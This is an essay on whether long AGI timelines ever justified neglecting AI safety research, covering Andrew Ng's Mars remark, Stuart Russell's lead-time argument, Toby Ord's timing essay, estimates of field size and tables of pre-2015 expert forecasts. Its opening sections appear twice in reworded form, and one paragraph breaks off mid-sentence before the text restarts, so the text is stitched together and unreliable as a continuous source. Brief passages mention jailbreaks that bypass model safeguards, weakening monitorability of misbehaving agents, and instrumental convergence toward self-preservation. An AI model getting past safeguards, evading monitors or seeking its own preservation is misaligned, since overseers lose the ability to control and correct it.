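# Whether long AGI timelines ever justified neglecting AI safety research

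## What was put off, and for what reasons?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Before about 2015, many AI researchers thought AGI was so far off that research on making it safe could wait. People still quote Andrew Ng's version of this view. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and in 2015 he was building it for the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that year, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle and overcrowd Mars in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could work on the problem productively yet. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands.

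Ng declined to do AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them pursue what people intend. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a single date or a probability distribution over dates. Expert surveys tend to use the terms "human-level" or "high-level" machine intelligence, which mean roughly the same thing as AGI.

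In 2015 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed AI safety research and listed the technical problems for which researchers could then seek funding: how to prove that a system has certain properties, how to ensure that a system that meets its specification does nothing else that is unwanted, how to stop outsiders from manipulating it, and how to keep people in control of it once it is running. None of these problems depends on the AI being malicious, so talk of AI "turning evil" describes the research poorly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger that a very capable system will pursue exactly the goal someone gave it, when that goal is a bad one, and take the resources people live on in order to reach it.

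### Four reasons for waiting

Ng's remark contains at least two arguments. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion of the interview (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter separated the question of how near AGI was from Ng's briefer objection that he saw no fruitful problem to work on. People often add that distant harms count for less and that the money and talent would do more good elsewhere. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

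The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from long timelines, writing in 2014 in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat* that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that people who worried had confused real advances in one aspect of AI with progress on the far larger task of building a mind with a will of its own. Ng gave more specific evidence. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel text in existence, much more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas.

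This was a good reason to think that something was missing in 2015, but a much weaker reason to think that finding it would take centuries. Someone could accept the whole argument and still be unsure whether the search would take twenty years or two hundred. The interviewer asked Ng specifically about the next forty years and remarked that Ng did not really answer. A distant date also justifies putting off safety work only if it is distant compared with the time that work needs, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell attacked the Mars comparison on this point.

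It is hard to find a sceptic who said outright that a catastrophe matters less because it comes later. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom, and did not want to criticise him by name, came close, telling the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make a list of the ten worst threats to humanity because it was "a second half of the 21st century problem". The academic may have been discounting the harm for its lateness, or may only have meant that later generations would have time to deal with it. In *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar made a different argument, that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the problem of control, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. Agar was discounting the harm for its improbability, which everyone does, since a one-in-a-thousand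 chance of a loss justifies about a thousandth of the effort that a certain loss would. Discounting for lateness raises the ethical question of whether a disaster in 2080 is less bad than the same disaster in 2030, which can't be settled by forecasting.

The claim that nobody could do anything useful yet is, I think it fair to say, Ng's real argument, and

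## What was put off, and for what reasons?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Before about 2015, many AI researchers thought AGI was so far off that research on making it safe could wait. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, expressed this opinion in a form that people still quote. In 2015, when he was building AI for the Chinese search company Baidu, he said in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might overcrowd Mars hundreds of years from now, but nobody could work on the problem productively yet. Ng said AI might turn evil in hundreds or maybe thousands of years.

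Ng declined to do AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them pursue what people intend. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a single date or as probabilities across many dates. Surveys of experts tend to use the terms "human-level" or "high-level" machine intelligence, which mean roughly the same thing as AGI.

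Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed AI safety research in 2015, listed the technical problems for which researchers could then seek funding: how to prove that a system has certain properties, how to ensure that a system which meets its specification does nothing else that is unwanted, how to stop outsiders from manipulating it, and how to keep people in control of it once it is running. None of these problems assumes that AI will "turn evil". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger that a very capable system would pursue exactly the goal someone gave it, that the goal would be a bad one, and that, to achieve it, the system would take the resources people live on.

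### Four reasons for waiting

Ng's remark contains at least two arguments. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion of the interview (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter separated the question of how near AGI was from Ng's briefer objection that he saw no fruitful problem to work on. People often add that distant harms count for less and that the money and talent would do more good elsewhere. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

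In 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat* that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Brooks thought the worriers had confused real advances in one aspect of AI with progress on the far larger task of building a mind with a will of its own. Ng's evidence was more specific. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the parallel text available, much more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas.

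This was a good reason to think that something was missing in 2015, but a much weaker reason to think that it would take centuries to find. Someone could accept the whole argument and still be unsure whether it would take twenty years or two hundred. (The interviewer asked Ng specifically about the next forty years, and remarked that Ng did not answer.) A distant date also justifies putting off safety work only if it is distant compared with the time that work needs, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell attacked the Mars comparison on this point.

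It is hard to find a sceptic who said outright that a catastrophe matters less because it comes later. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom, and did not want to criticise him in public, came close. The academic told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make their list of the ten worst threats to humanity, and called it "a second half of the 21st century problem". The academic may have meant that a later catastrophe matters less, or only that later generations would have time to deal with it.

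In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar made a different argument that is easily confused with this one. He argued that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the problem of control, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. This is a discount for improbability, which nearly everyone accepts in some form. Whether a disaster in 2080 is less bad than the same disaster in 2030 is an ethical question that forecasts cannot answer.

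The Mars comparison rests mainly on the claim that nobody could do anything useful yet. Mars has no settlers, so there is no housing or air supply to study. Whether the claim is true does not depend on how far away AGI is. Open Philanthropy described a milder version, in which the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand. Early efforts would then prove redundant or inefficient. The economist Robin Hanson argued for delay on similar grounds. Open Philanthropy itself favored starting early, partly because AGI might come sooner than expected and partly because a mature research field takes years to grow.

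Some evidence counts against the strong form of the claim. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, invited research proposals in 2015, it received more than 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million. Money attracts proposals, and the applications are not evidence that the projects would have helped anyone, but many researchers could at least name something they wanted to try.

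A final reason was that the same people could have been working on other problems. Ng told Splinter that the bigger worry was the effect of smart machines on jobs. According to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, he expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or payments to people who study. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes a present-day version of the argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI is already doing harm and that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made things worse. This argument depends heavily on how many people already work on safety. It may be decisive against hiring the thousandth safety researcher but have little force against hiring the tenth. It also applies more easily to individuals than to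 a whole field. Ng had unusual skills and other uses for them, and his statement that "I don't work on" the problem is weaker than a claim that nobody should.

Ng still rejects the worry, though his reasons have changed. In February 2026 he said that AGI, by which he meant AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can, was decades away (PYMNTS, *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*). That is much sooner than the centuries he mentioned in 2015, although he was then talking about AI "turning evil" rather than the arrival of AGI. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction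 was roughly one in 10 million over a century.

If that estimate is right, when AGI arrives hardly matters, because so small a risk would justify little research on extinction even if AGI were due next year. The alternative use of talent has also changed. In *Seedance makes a splash, Nvidia's AI-guided designs, robots learn to forge*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Ng argues that AI is creating far more jobs than it destroys.

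Most of Ng's colleagues now seem to lean against his view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 78% of AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with quite different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Not knowing the ideas may make people complacent, but people who already find the worry silly also have little reason to read about it.

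### How much neglect?

"Neglecting" safety research could mean doing none of it, leaving it to a handful of researchers, or declining to fund a large programme. Long timelines might justify the last without justifying the first, which the well-known sceptics seldom defended. Ng said in 2016 that he did not object to people starting committees to study the danger, but did not want to be on one.

Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, went further, saying that even a very unlikely and very distant risk called for thought, precautionary measures and guidelines, as quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). LeCun's model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began before genetic engineering was in wide use, and he added that there was "quite a bit of time". A commenter in the forum discussion of Ng's interview summarised a talk of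 LeCun's as approving of discussion but opposing action, though a listener's paraphrase is weaker evidence than LeCun's own words. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists also cited as a voice of restraint, thought the stakes high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance of trouble was small.

Some of the sceptics' reluctance had little to do with timelines. LeCun had complained in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", and Alexander suggests that researchers were weighing the benefit of some early work on a remote threat against the risk of a backlash. A scientist who remembered those collapses could want the subject studied but kept out of the newspapers.

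The effort around 2014 was tiny. Almost all of it came from two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005 and directed by Bostrom. Open Philanthropy gives MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and the Oxford institute's 2013 budget as about $1 million, though the Oxford institute also studied other threats to humanity. The world spent about $1.75 million on the problem in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, according to a later tally of budgets. The tally covers only organisations that worked explicitly on the risk from superintelligence, and leaves out computer scientists who studied verification or control for other reasons. Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was more than five times the 2014 total, although the institute spread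 it over several years and spent part of it on law and economics.

Head counts are rougher. In an interview reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom guessed that "probably about six people" in the world were working on how to control a superintelligence. For later years, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites a count by Benjamin Todd of about 30 technical safety researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022, against more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. The same author's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the 2022 figure at 300, three times Todd's count. It estimates that by 2025 the field had grown to the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others, in areas such as policy. Readers objected that this estimate omits researchers outside self-described AI safety organisations and includes some staff inside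 them who do other work. After any plausible correction, the number of specialists in 2014 was still small, probably between half a dozen and a few dozen.

So when sceptics said that safety research could wait, they were in practice defending a world with only a handful of safety researchers. Alexander noticed that the other side was asking for much the same thing. The sceptics, he wrote, thought that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but that "a couple of bright people" should probably start on preliminary aspects of the problem. The believers made the same two points in the opposite order. Russell ended a chapter of *Human Compatible* with this passage, according to Alexander's *Book Review* of it. The two camps also didn't divide neatly over dates. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's outgoing director, both expected human-level AI later than the average AI scientist in a recent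 survey did.

The joke somewhat understates the disagreement. If everyone had wanted only a couple of bright people working on the problem, everyone should have been content in 2014, when a couple already were. Alexander conceded in the same essay that the two sides differed very seriously over how quickly to act. They disagreed mostly about whether people could deal with the problem when they came to it, or whether AI might improve so fast at some point that the work had to be finished beforehand. That disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted the same timeline.

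In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the two sides of the dispute as perfectly sensible opposing positions. One camp said that extremely advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years and that preparing for it could take years or decades, so work should begin at once. The other saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced within, say, thirty years, and preferred to deal with existing problems such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner's judgment seems fair as a description of the people involved. But in her account, both camps assume that preparing is worthwhile if AGI is near and a waste if it is not. The second assumption is doubtful, because whether thirty years is enough time depends on whether the problem takes five years to solve or forty.

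A decision should be judged by how well it used the information available at the time, because luck affects the result. A householder who cancels the fire insurance to save a few pounds chooses badly even if the house never burns. The rapid progress of AI since 2015 is therefore not enough by itself to show that people were wrong to postpone safety research, nor would slow progress have shown that they were right.

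## How long might safety research take?

Russell objects that the Mars comparison leaves out how long the work would take. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks readers to imagine a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argues that people would start a worldwide emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

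He had used a similar analogy in 2014 in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In their analogy, a superior alien civilisation tells humanity that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity tells it to call again when it gets here. The four thought people were treating AI in more or less this way.

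Both stories rest on a rule about lead time, which is the number of years it takes to develop, test and adopt a safety measure before anyone needs it. If AGI will arrive in year A and the safety measure takes L years, work has to start by year A − L. Russell's own timeline was about eighty years, as Robin Hanson notes in a critical 2020 review of the book, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Counting from 2019, that puts AGI in 2099. If the lead time is ten years, work could have waited until 2089, but if it is eighty, work had to start in 2019. The forecast therefore can't settle when to start without an estimate of the lead time.

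The rule sometimes supports the sceptics. If Ng was right that AI would not turn evil for hundreds of years, delaying safety research by a few decades was harmless on almost any guess about how long the research would take. If AGI was forty years away, the period his interviewer asked about, the same delay was harmless only if the research would take much less than forty years. The rule also gives only the latest possible start, with no margin for error in either the time until AGI or the time the research needs, and in 2015 both were guesses.

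Russell also objected to the Mars comparison because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas people were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He wrote that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe. This is a good answer to the suggestion that AGI was just a fantasy, but it doesn't help us estimate how long safety research would take.

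### The parts of a lead time

A research problem's serial depth is the number of steps that have to be done one after another, however many people are available. Russell described such a sequence in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), interview notes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thought the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. About a dozen researchers might begin one at a retreat lasting a week or two. Publishing it and getting some useful results would then take a few years. Only after that were government funders, such as the US military's research agency DARPA, likely to pay for a full programme. On this account, an ordinary research programme was several years away even if everyone had agreed that week to start one. Private money came sooner, with the Future of Life Institute inviting proposals by 2015, so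 funders could at least change the order of the steps.

A field also needs people. If it has 10 researchers, needs 1,000, and doubles in size every two years, it will take about 13 years to get there, because growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings. Ten is a realistic starting point for 2014, given Bostrom's guess of about six. Two years is a realistic doubling time, though perhaps a hopeful one. If the field grew from 10 specialists in 2014 to about 600 technical workers in 2025, it doubled every 1.9 years. If there were really 40 specialists in 2014, it doubled every 2.8 years, and growing from 10 to 1,000 at that pace would take almost 19 years. The tally behind the figure of 600 fits even slower growth of 21% a year since 2010, and at that rate the same growth would take 24 years.

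The time it takes to train researchers limits how fast the field can grow. If a doctorate takes five years and the field doubles every two, the students who graduate this year started when the field was less than a fifth of its present size. To sustain that growth with new graduates alone, every researcher, including the newest, would have to take on about two new students a year. A field growing that fast therefore has to attract people who have already trained in something else. Russell told GiveWell that this was hard in 2014, because some AI researchers saw long-term risk as a less than serious subject and some took any mention of it as an attack on their field. Nobody knew whether the problem needed 50 researchers or 1,000, but recruiting or training 1,000 would have taken a long time.

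The remaining part is adoption. Companies have to build a safety method into their products, engineers have to agree on standards for it, and legislatures may have to require it of firms that would rather not pay for it. How long this takes depends on the remedy. Russell wanted AI researchers to stop designing machines that pursue a fixed objective and to build machines that work out what people prefer. Hanson calls this a huge and expensive change for AI and related disciplines, and thinks its size explains why Russell wants to start even eighty years ahead. A filter that a company can add to a finished product takes much less time to adopt. So two people who expect AGI at the same time will disagree about when to start if one thinks AI needs new foundations and the other thinks it needs better filters.

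These periods overlap. Researchers publish while their field is growing, and companies can adopt early results before later ones exist. Adding the periods together therefore overestimates the lead time, although the total can't be shorter than the longest period.

### Growing the field before using it

People who start early still have to choose what to work on first. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay on existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He gives one main reason to delay and four reasons to hurry.

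The reason to delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to attack it, so early work is less well aimed. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord blames her for leaving herself exposed to this bad luck when she could have waited until she knew more, though not for failing to foresee it.

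Course setting is a reason to hurry, because a movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it turns round. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one danger when it should train generalists. Self-improvement is another reason to hurry, because its benefits last longer if it happens early. A person benefits for longer from a degree taken early in a career, and an organisation benefits for longer if it becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse sooner.

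Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but recruiting people can increase the available labour far more. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. The growth slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

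Serial depth is the last of the four, and the one Ord was least sure of. Deep research may be like building a skyscraper, where the structure of one storey has to be finished before the next is started. But the examples he knew from the business literature reached back a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell how this compared with the downside of working on the wrong problem. A couple of years looks short for safety research. Business projects mostly combine things that somebody already knows how to make, whereas Russell expected the field to need a few years before a full programme could even begin, though neither he nor Ord had measured anything.

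Ord also guessed that direct research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. If both are measured against the same baseline, his figures make an hour of recruiting worth a hundred times as much as an hour of research. He called the figures quite plausible but gave no calculation for them.

Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that most research on specific risks should come in the decades after. He thought there was time because experts in a recent survey had given even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, some 25 to 35 years away. But if a field takes 13 to 24 years to grow from 10 people to 1,000, one that started in 2014 would reach 1,000 between 2027 and 2038. Even someone who accepted all of Ord's case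 for putting off research would have had to start recruiting almost immediately.

Ord allowed for some early research too, to find out whether a risk was credible, to win academic respect for the subject, and to keep donors and recruits interested. He regarded all of this as a means to growth or course setting, though it blurs his division of labour. One reader replied that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it. The reader added that trying something concrete teaches lessons that theorising can't, and that a movement that keeps postponing its real work may break up before doing it. In an addendum, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with a further reason for early research, as a hedge. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each piece of work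 already done will count for more.

In January 2026, a moderator of the forum that had hosted the essay asked its readers whether they should have spent more of the past decade on growth and less on research. The few who commented leaned towards yes. One thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, but was reluctant to be very confident because the movement had clearly been a success.

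### How well the asteroid comparison holds up

Astronomers can work out an asteroid's date and path decades ahead, and the physics of deflecting one is well established, so only the engineering is missing. In 2014 nobody knew when AGI would come, what kind of machine it would be, or which of its failures would be dangerous. Hanson makes this objection in his review. He compares the warning about AI to hearing that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us one day, and that we will slowly learn more about it, with a lot more known a decade beforehand. He also compares it to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. In such cases, he thinks it is usually best to collect general resources and wait.

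Hanson adds that people have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures. Advanced AI might turn out to be many small services, none of which acts on a global scale, as Eric Drexler has suggested. In that case, Russell's remedy would be meant for a kind of machine that nobody builds.

He is right that the asteroid analogy makes early technical work look more promising than it was. An engineer who knows the mass and path of a rock can design something to deflect it, but a design for controlling an unknown machine may be useless when the machine appears. Yet Russell wanted to start at once because nobody could say how long a solution would take, and this is even more true of an unknown "thing" than of an asteroid. Ignorance about the problem lowers the value of early research, but it also makes it riskier to assume that a short lead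 time will be enough. The year 1500 is also an extreme choice, because nobody then could have run an experiment on a nucleus, while AI researchers in 2014 could at least build learning machines and study how they went wrong. Russell told GiveWell that the case for delay was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because progress in many parts of AI had sped up.

The alien message is a closer match, since its recipients know roughly when the visitors will come but almost nothing about what they will do. A sensible government might well spend the first years training scientists and building better telescopes. Hanson and Ord both recommend something similar, but Hanson's general resources could be savings, which cannot buy 1,000 experienced researchers in the year they turn out to be needed.

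### Lead times since 2015

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a guess that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on alignment (making AI pursue what people intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take about fifty years. The author admits that progress may not be steady, because easy discoveries run out, the number of researchers changes, and later researchers can do more relevant work by experimenting on machines more like the ones that will matter. The author's purposes allow for an error of up to a factor of ten, so the work could take anywhere from five to five hundred years. Most of the sceptics could safely wait if it took five years, but even Ng's centuries might not be enough if it took five hundred.

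The bottom of that range is now hard to believe. The British government's AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that "alignment is not solved". Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with growing independence, will always behave as intended. OpenAI also says it is still pursuing technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, and quotes its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution". So eleven years were not enough, though the effort was small and a larger one might have got further. Because the work is unfinished, we also can't tell whether it will take twelve years in total or fifty.

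Progress on narrower problems has been much faster. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes tests in which experts searched for a "universal jailbreak", a general way to bypass a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The experts could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

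Progress can also go backwards, which a steady percentage point a year doesn't allow for. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

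The best recent evidence for Ord's nearsightedness comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes giving some of the company's staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It is hard to see how anyone could have written those tests in 2015, when there was no such model to observe. Some safety research therefore can't begin until dangerous systems have nearly arrived, and it will be late unless developers stop and wait for it, as OpenAI did.

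Adoption has been slow and has not lasted. In May 2026, more than a decade after Ng's interview, OpenAI (2026) described how its safety practices fit what it called emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It said its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling the most serious risks, remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had written most of the original framework in December 2023. By August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered that version obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Companies and legislators may have to repeat this process each time the systems change, and each round needs its own lead time.

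## How likely did experts before 2015 think an early arrival was?

The forecasts that reassured Ord gave even odds of AGI by 2040 or 2050, but they also gave some chance of it coming much sooner. Putting off safety research in 2014 was justified only if the near-term probability mass, the share of a forecast's probability that falls within the next decade or two, was small. A field that needed at least 13 years to grow would not have been ready for an AGI built in 2030 if it had waited even five years to start.

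Experts had been giving dates for the arrival of AGI since 1972. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, lists 20 surveys, 13 of them from before 2015. The older surveys asked each person for a single date. Most of those from 2009 onwards asked for the years by which AGI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Only answers of this kind show how much probability a person put on an early arrival.

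### Polls that asked for one date

The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the earliest poll in 1973. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to build a computer as intelligent as a human adult. Nobody chose five years, 1 chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) prints these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head counts. If so, 29% of those who answered expected human-level AI by 1992 and another 31% by 2022.

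Michie gave no response rate, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The choices were also coarse, since a person who expected AGI in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

In 2005 William Bainbridge reported a survey of 26 contributors to a series of reports on converging technologies, such as nanotechnology and cognitive science. Few of them worked in AI. Their median date for having the computing power and knowledge to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein received 888 answers to an online poll. The median answer was between 2030 and 2050, but Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) say in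 *Machine Intelligence Survey* that optimists dominated the poll.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the field's founding workshop. The audience included all the surviving participants of that workshop and many other prominent researchers. The organisers asked them to vote on the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) said it would take more than fifty years, another 50 said it would never happen, and only 9 (7%) chose a date within 25 years.

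The audience also included students. In AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser suggests that many of the voters were probably students rather than experts, and that some may have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness. Other votes from the same day, which Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, support the second suggestion, since the audience was evidently less sceptical about machines that simulate human thought than about machines that copy everything about us. Asked how soon people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, 49% said that they already did or would within fifty years. Only 21% answered "never", compared with 41% on the "every aspect" question.

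A single date also hides a person's uncertainty. A researcher who thought AGI would most likely take sixty years, but saw a 15% chance of it within twenty, would have voted for "more than 50 years" along with someone who thought twenty years impossible. The AI@50 votes therefore don't show how likely these researchers would have said an early arrival was. The "never" votes are harder to reconcile with seeing some chance of an early arrival, at least when they came from people who understood the question as one about ability.

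### Polls that asked for probabilities

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. All but four were doing AI research, and six were doctoral students. The milestones included passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation, and doing science worthy of a Nobel prize. Even the most pessimistic respondents gave at least a 10% chance of reaching some milestone within a few decades. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with those of AI@50, but that is hard to reconcile with the vote there, in which 82% said more than fifty years or never.

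In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence that their Oxford institute had organised. They asked when a machine would be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of the participants, and two of them thought such a machine impossible. When asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of such a machine, the middle half of respondents gave dates from 2040 to 2080.

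In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, about half of whom worked on AGI. He asked them about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Such AI might come before AI that can also do everything else. AI Impacts lists no response rate for the interviews.

Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these polls in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They told people to assume that no great disruption would halt science, and allowed "never" as an answer. They approached four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of large claims; attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

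The table gives the median dates for each of the four groups. The last column is a rough estimate of the chance of arrival by 2034, twenty years after 2014.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance by 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 | unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | 38% |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | about 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | 21% |
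| Kruel's interviews | 37 | unknown | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 | 46% |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 28% |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 37% |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 29% |
| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 25% |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 37% |

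Some summaries misreport the dates given by the most-cited authors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists them as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the dates for all four groups combined. This puts the most-cited authors' date for a 50% chance ten years too early. People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers and pulled the combined median for a 50% chance down to 2040, while the other three groups put it at 2048 or 2050.

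The groups differed more over what would happen after human-level AI arrived. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance that AI far beyond human ability would follow within thirty years, while the people from the AGI conferences gave 90%. On average, the most-cited authors put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 8%, and the AGI conference group put it at 24%. Even an 8% chance makes it hard to justify leaving the subject to half a dozen people.

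### The chance of an arrival by 2034

The figures in the last column come from a straight line between the 10% date and the 50% date. In Müller and Bostrom's combined figures, the probability rises by 40 percentage points in the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, or about 2.2 points a year, so it reaches about 37% by 2034. The Winter Intelligence dates are later and further apart, so the probability rises by only 1.8 points a year and has only six years to rise by 2034, when it reaches 21%. For the most-cited authors, the 2034 figure is 25%.

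These figures are rough because the straight line between the 10% and 50% dates is a guess. The dates show only that the probability in between is from 10% to 50%. Other smooth paths give similar answers. For example, if AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it had not already arrived, the figures would be 39% instead of 37% and 23% instead of 21%. But someone who expected a breakthrough around 2038 would put nearly all the rise in probability after 2034.

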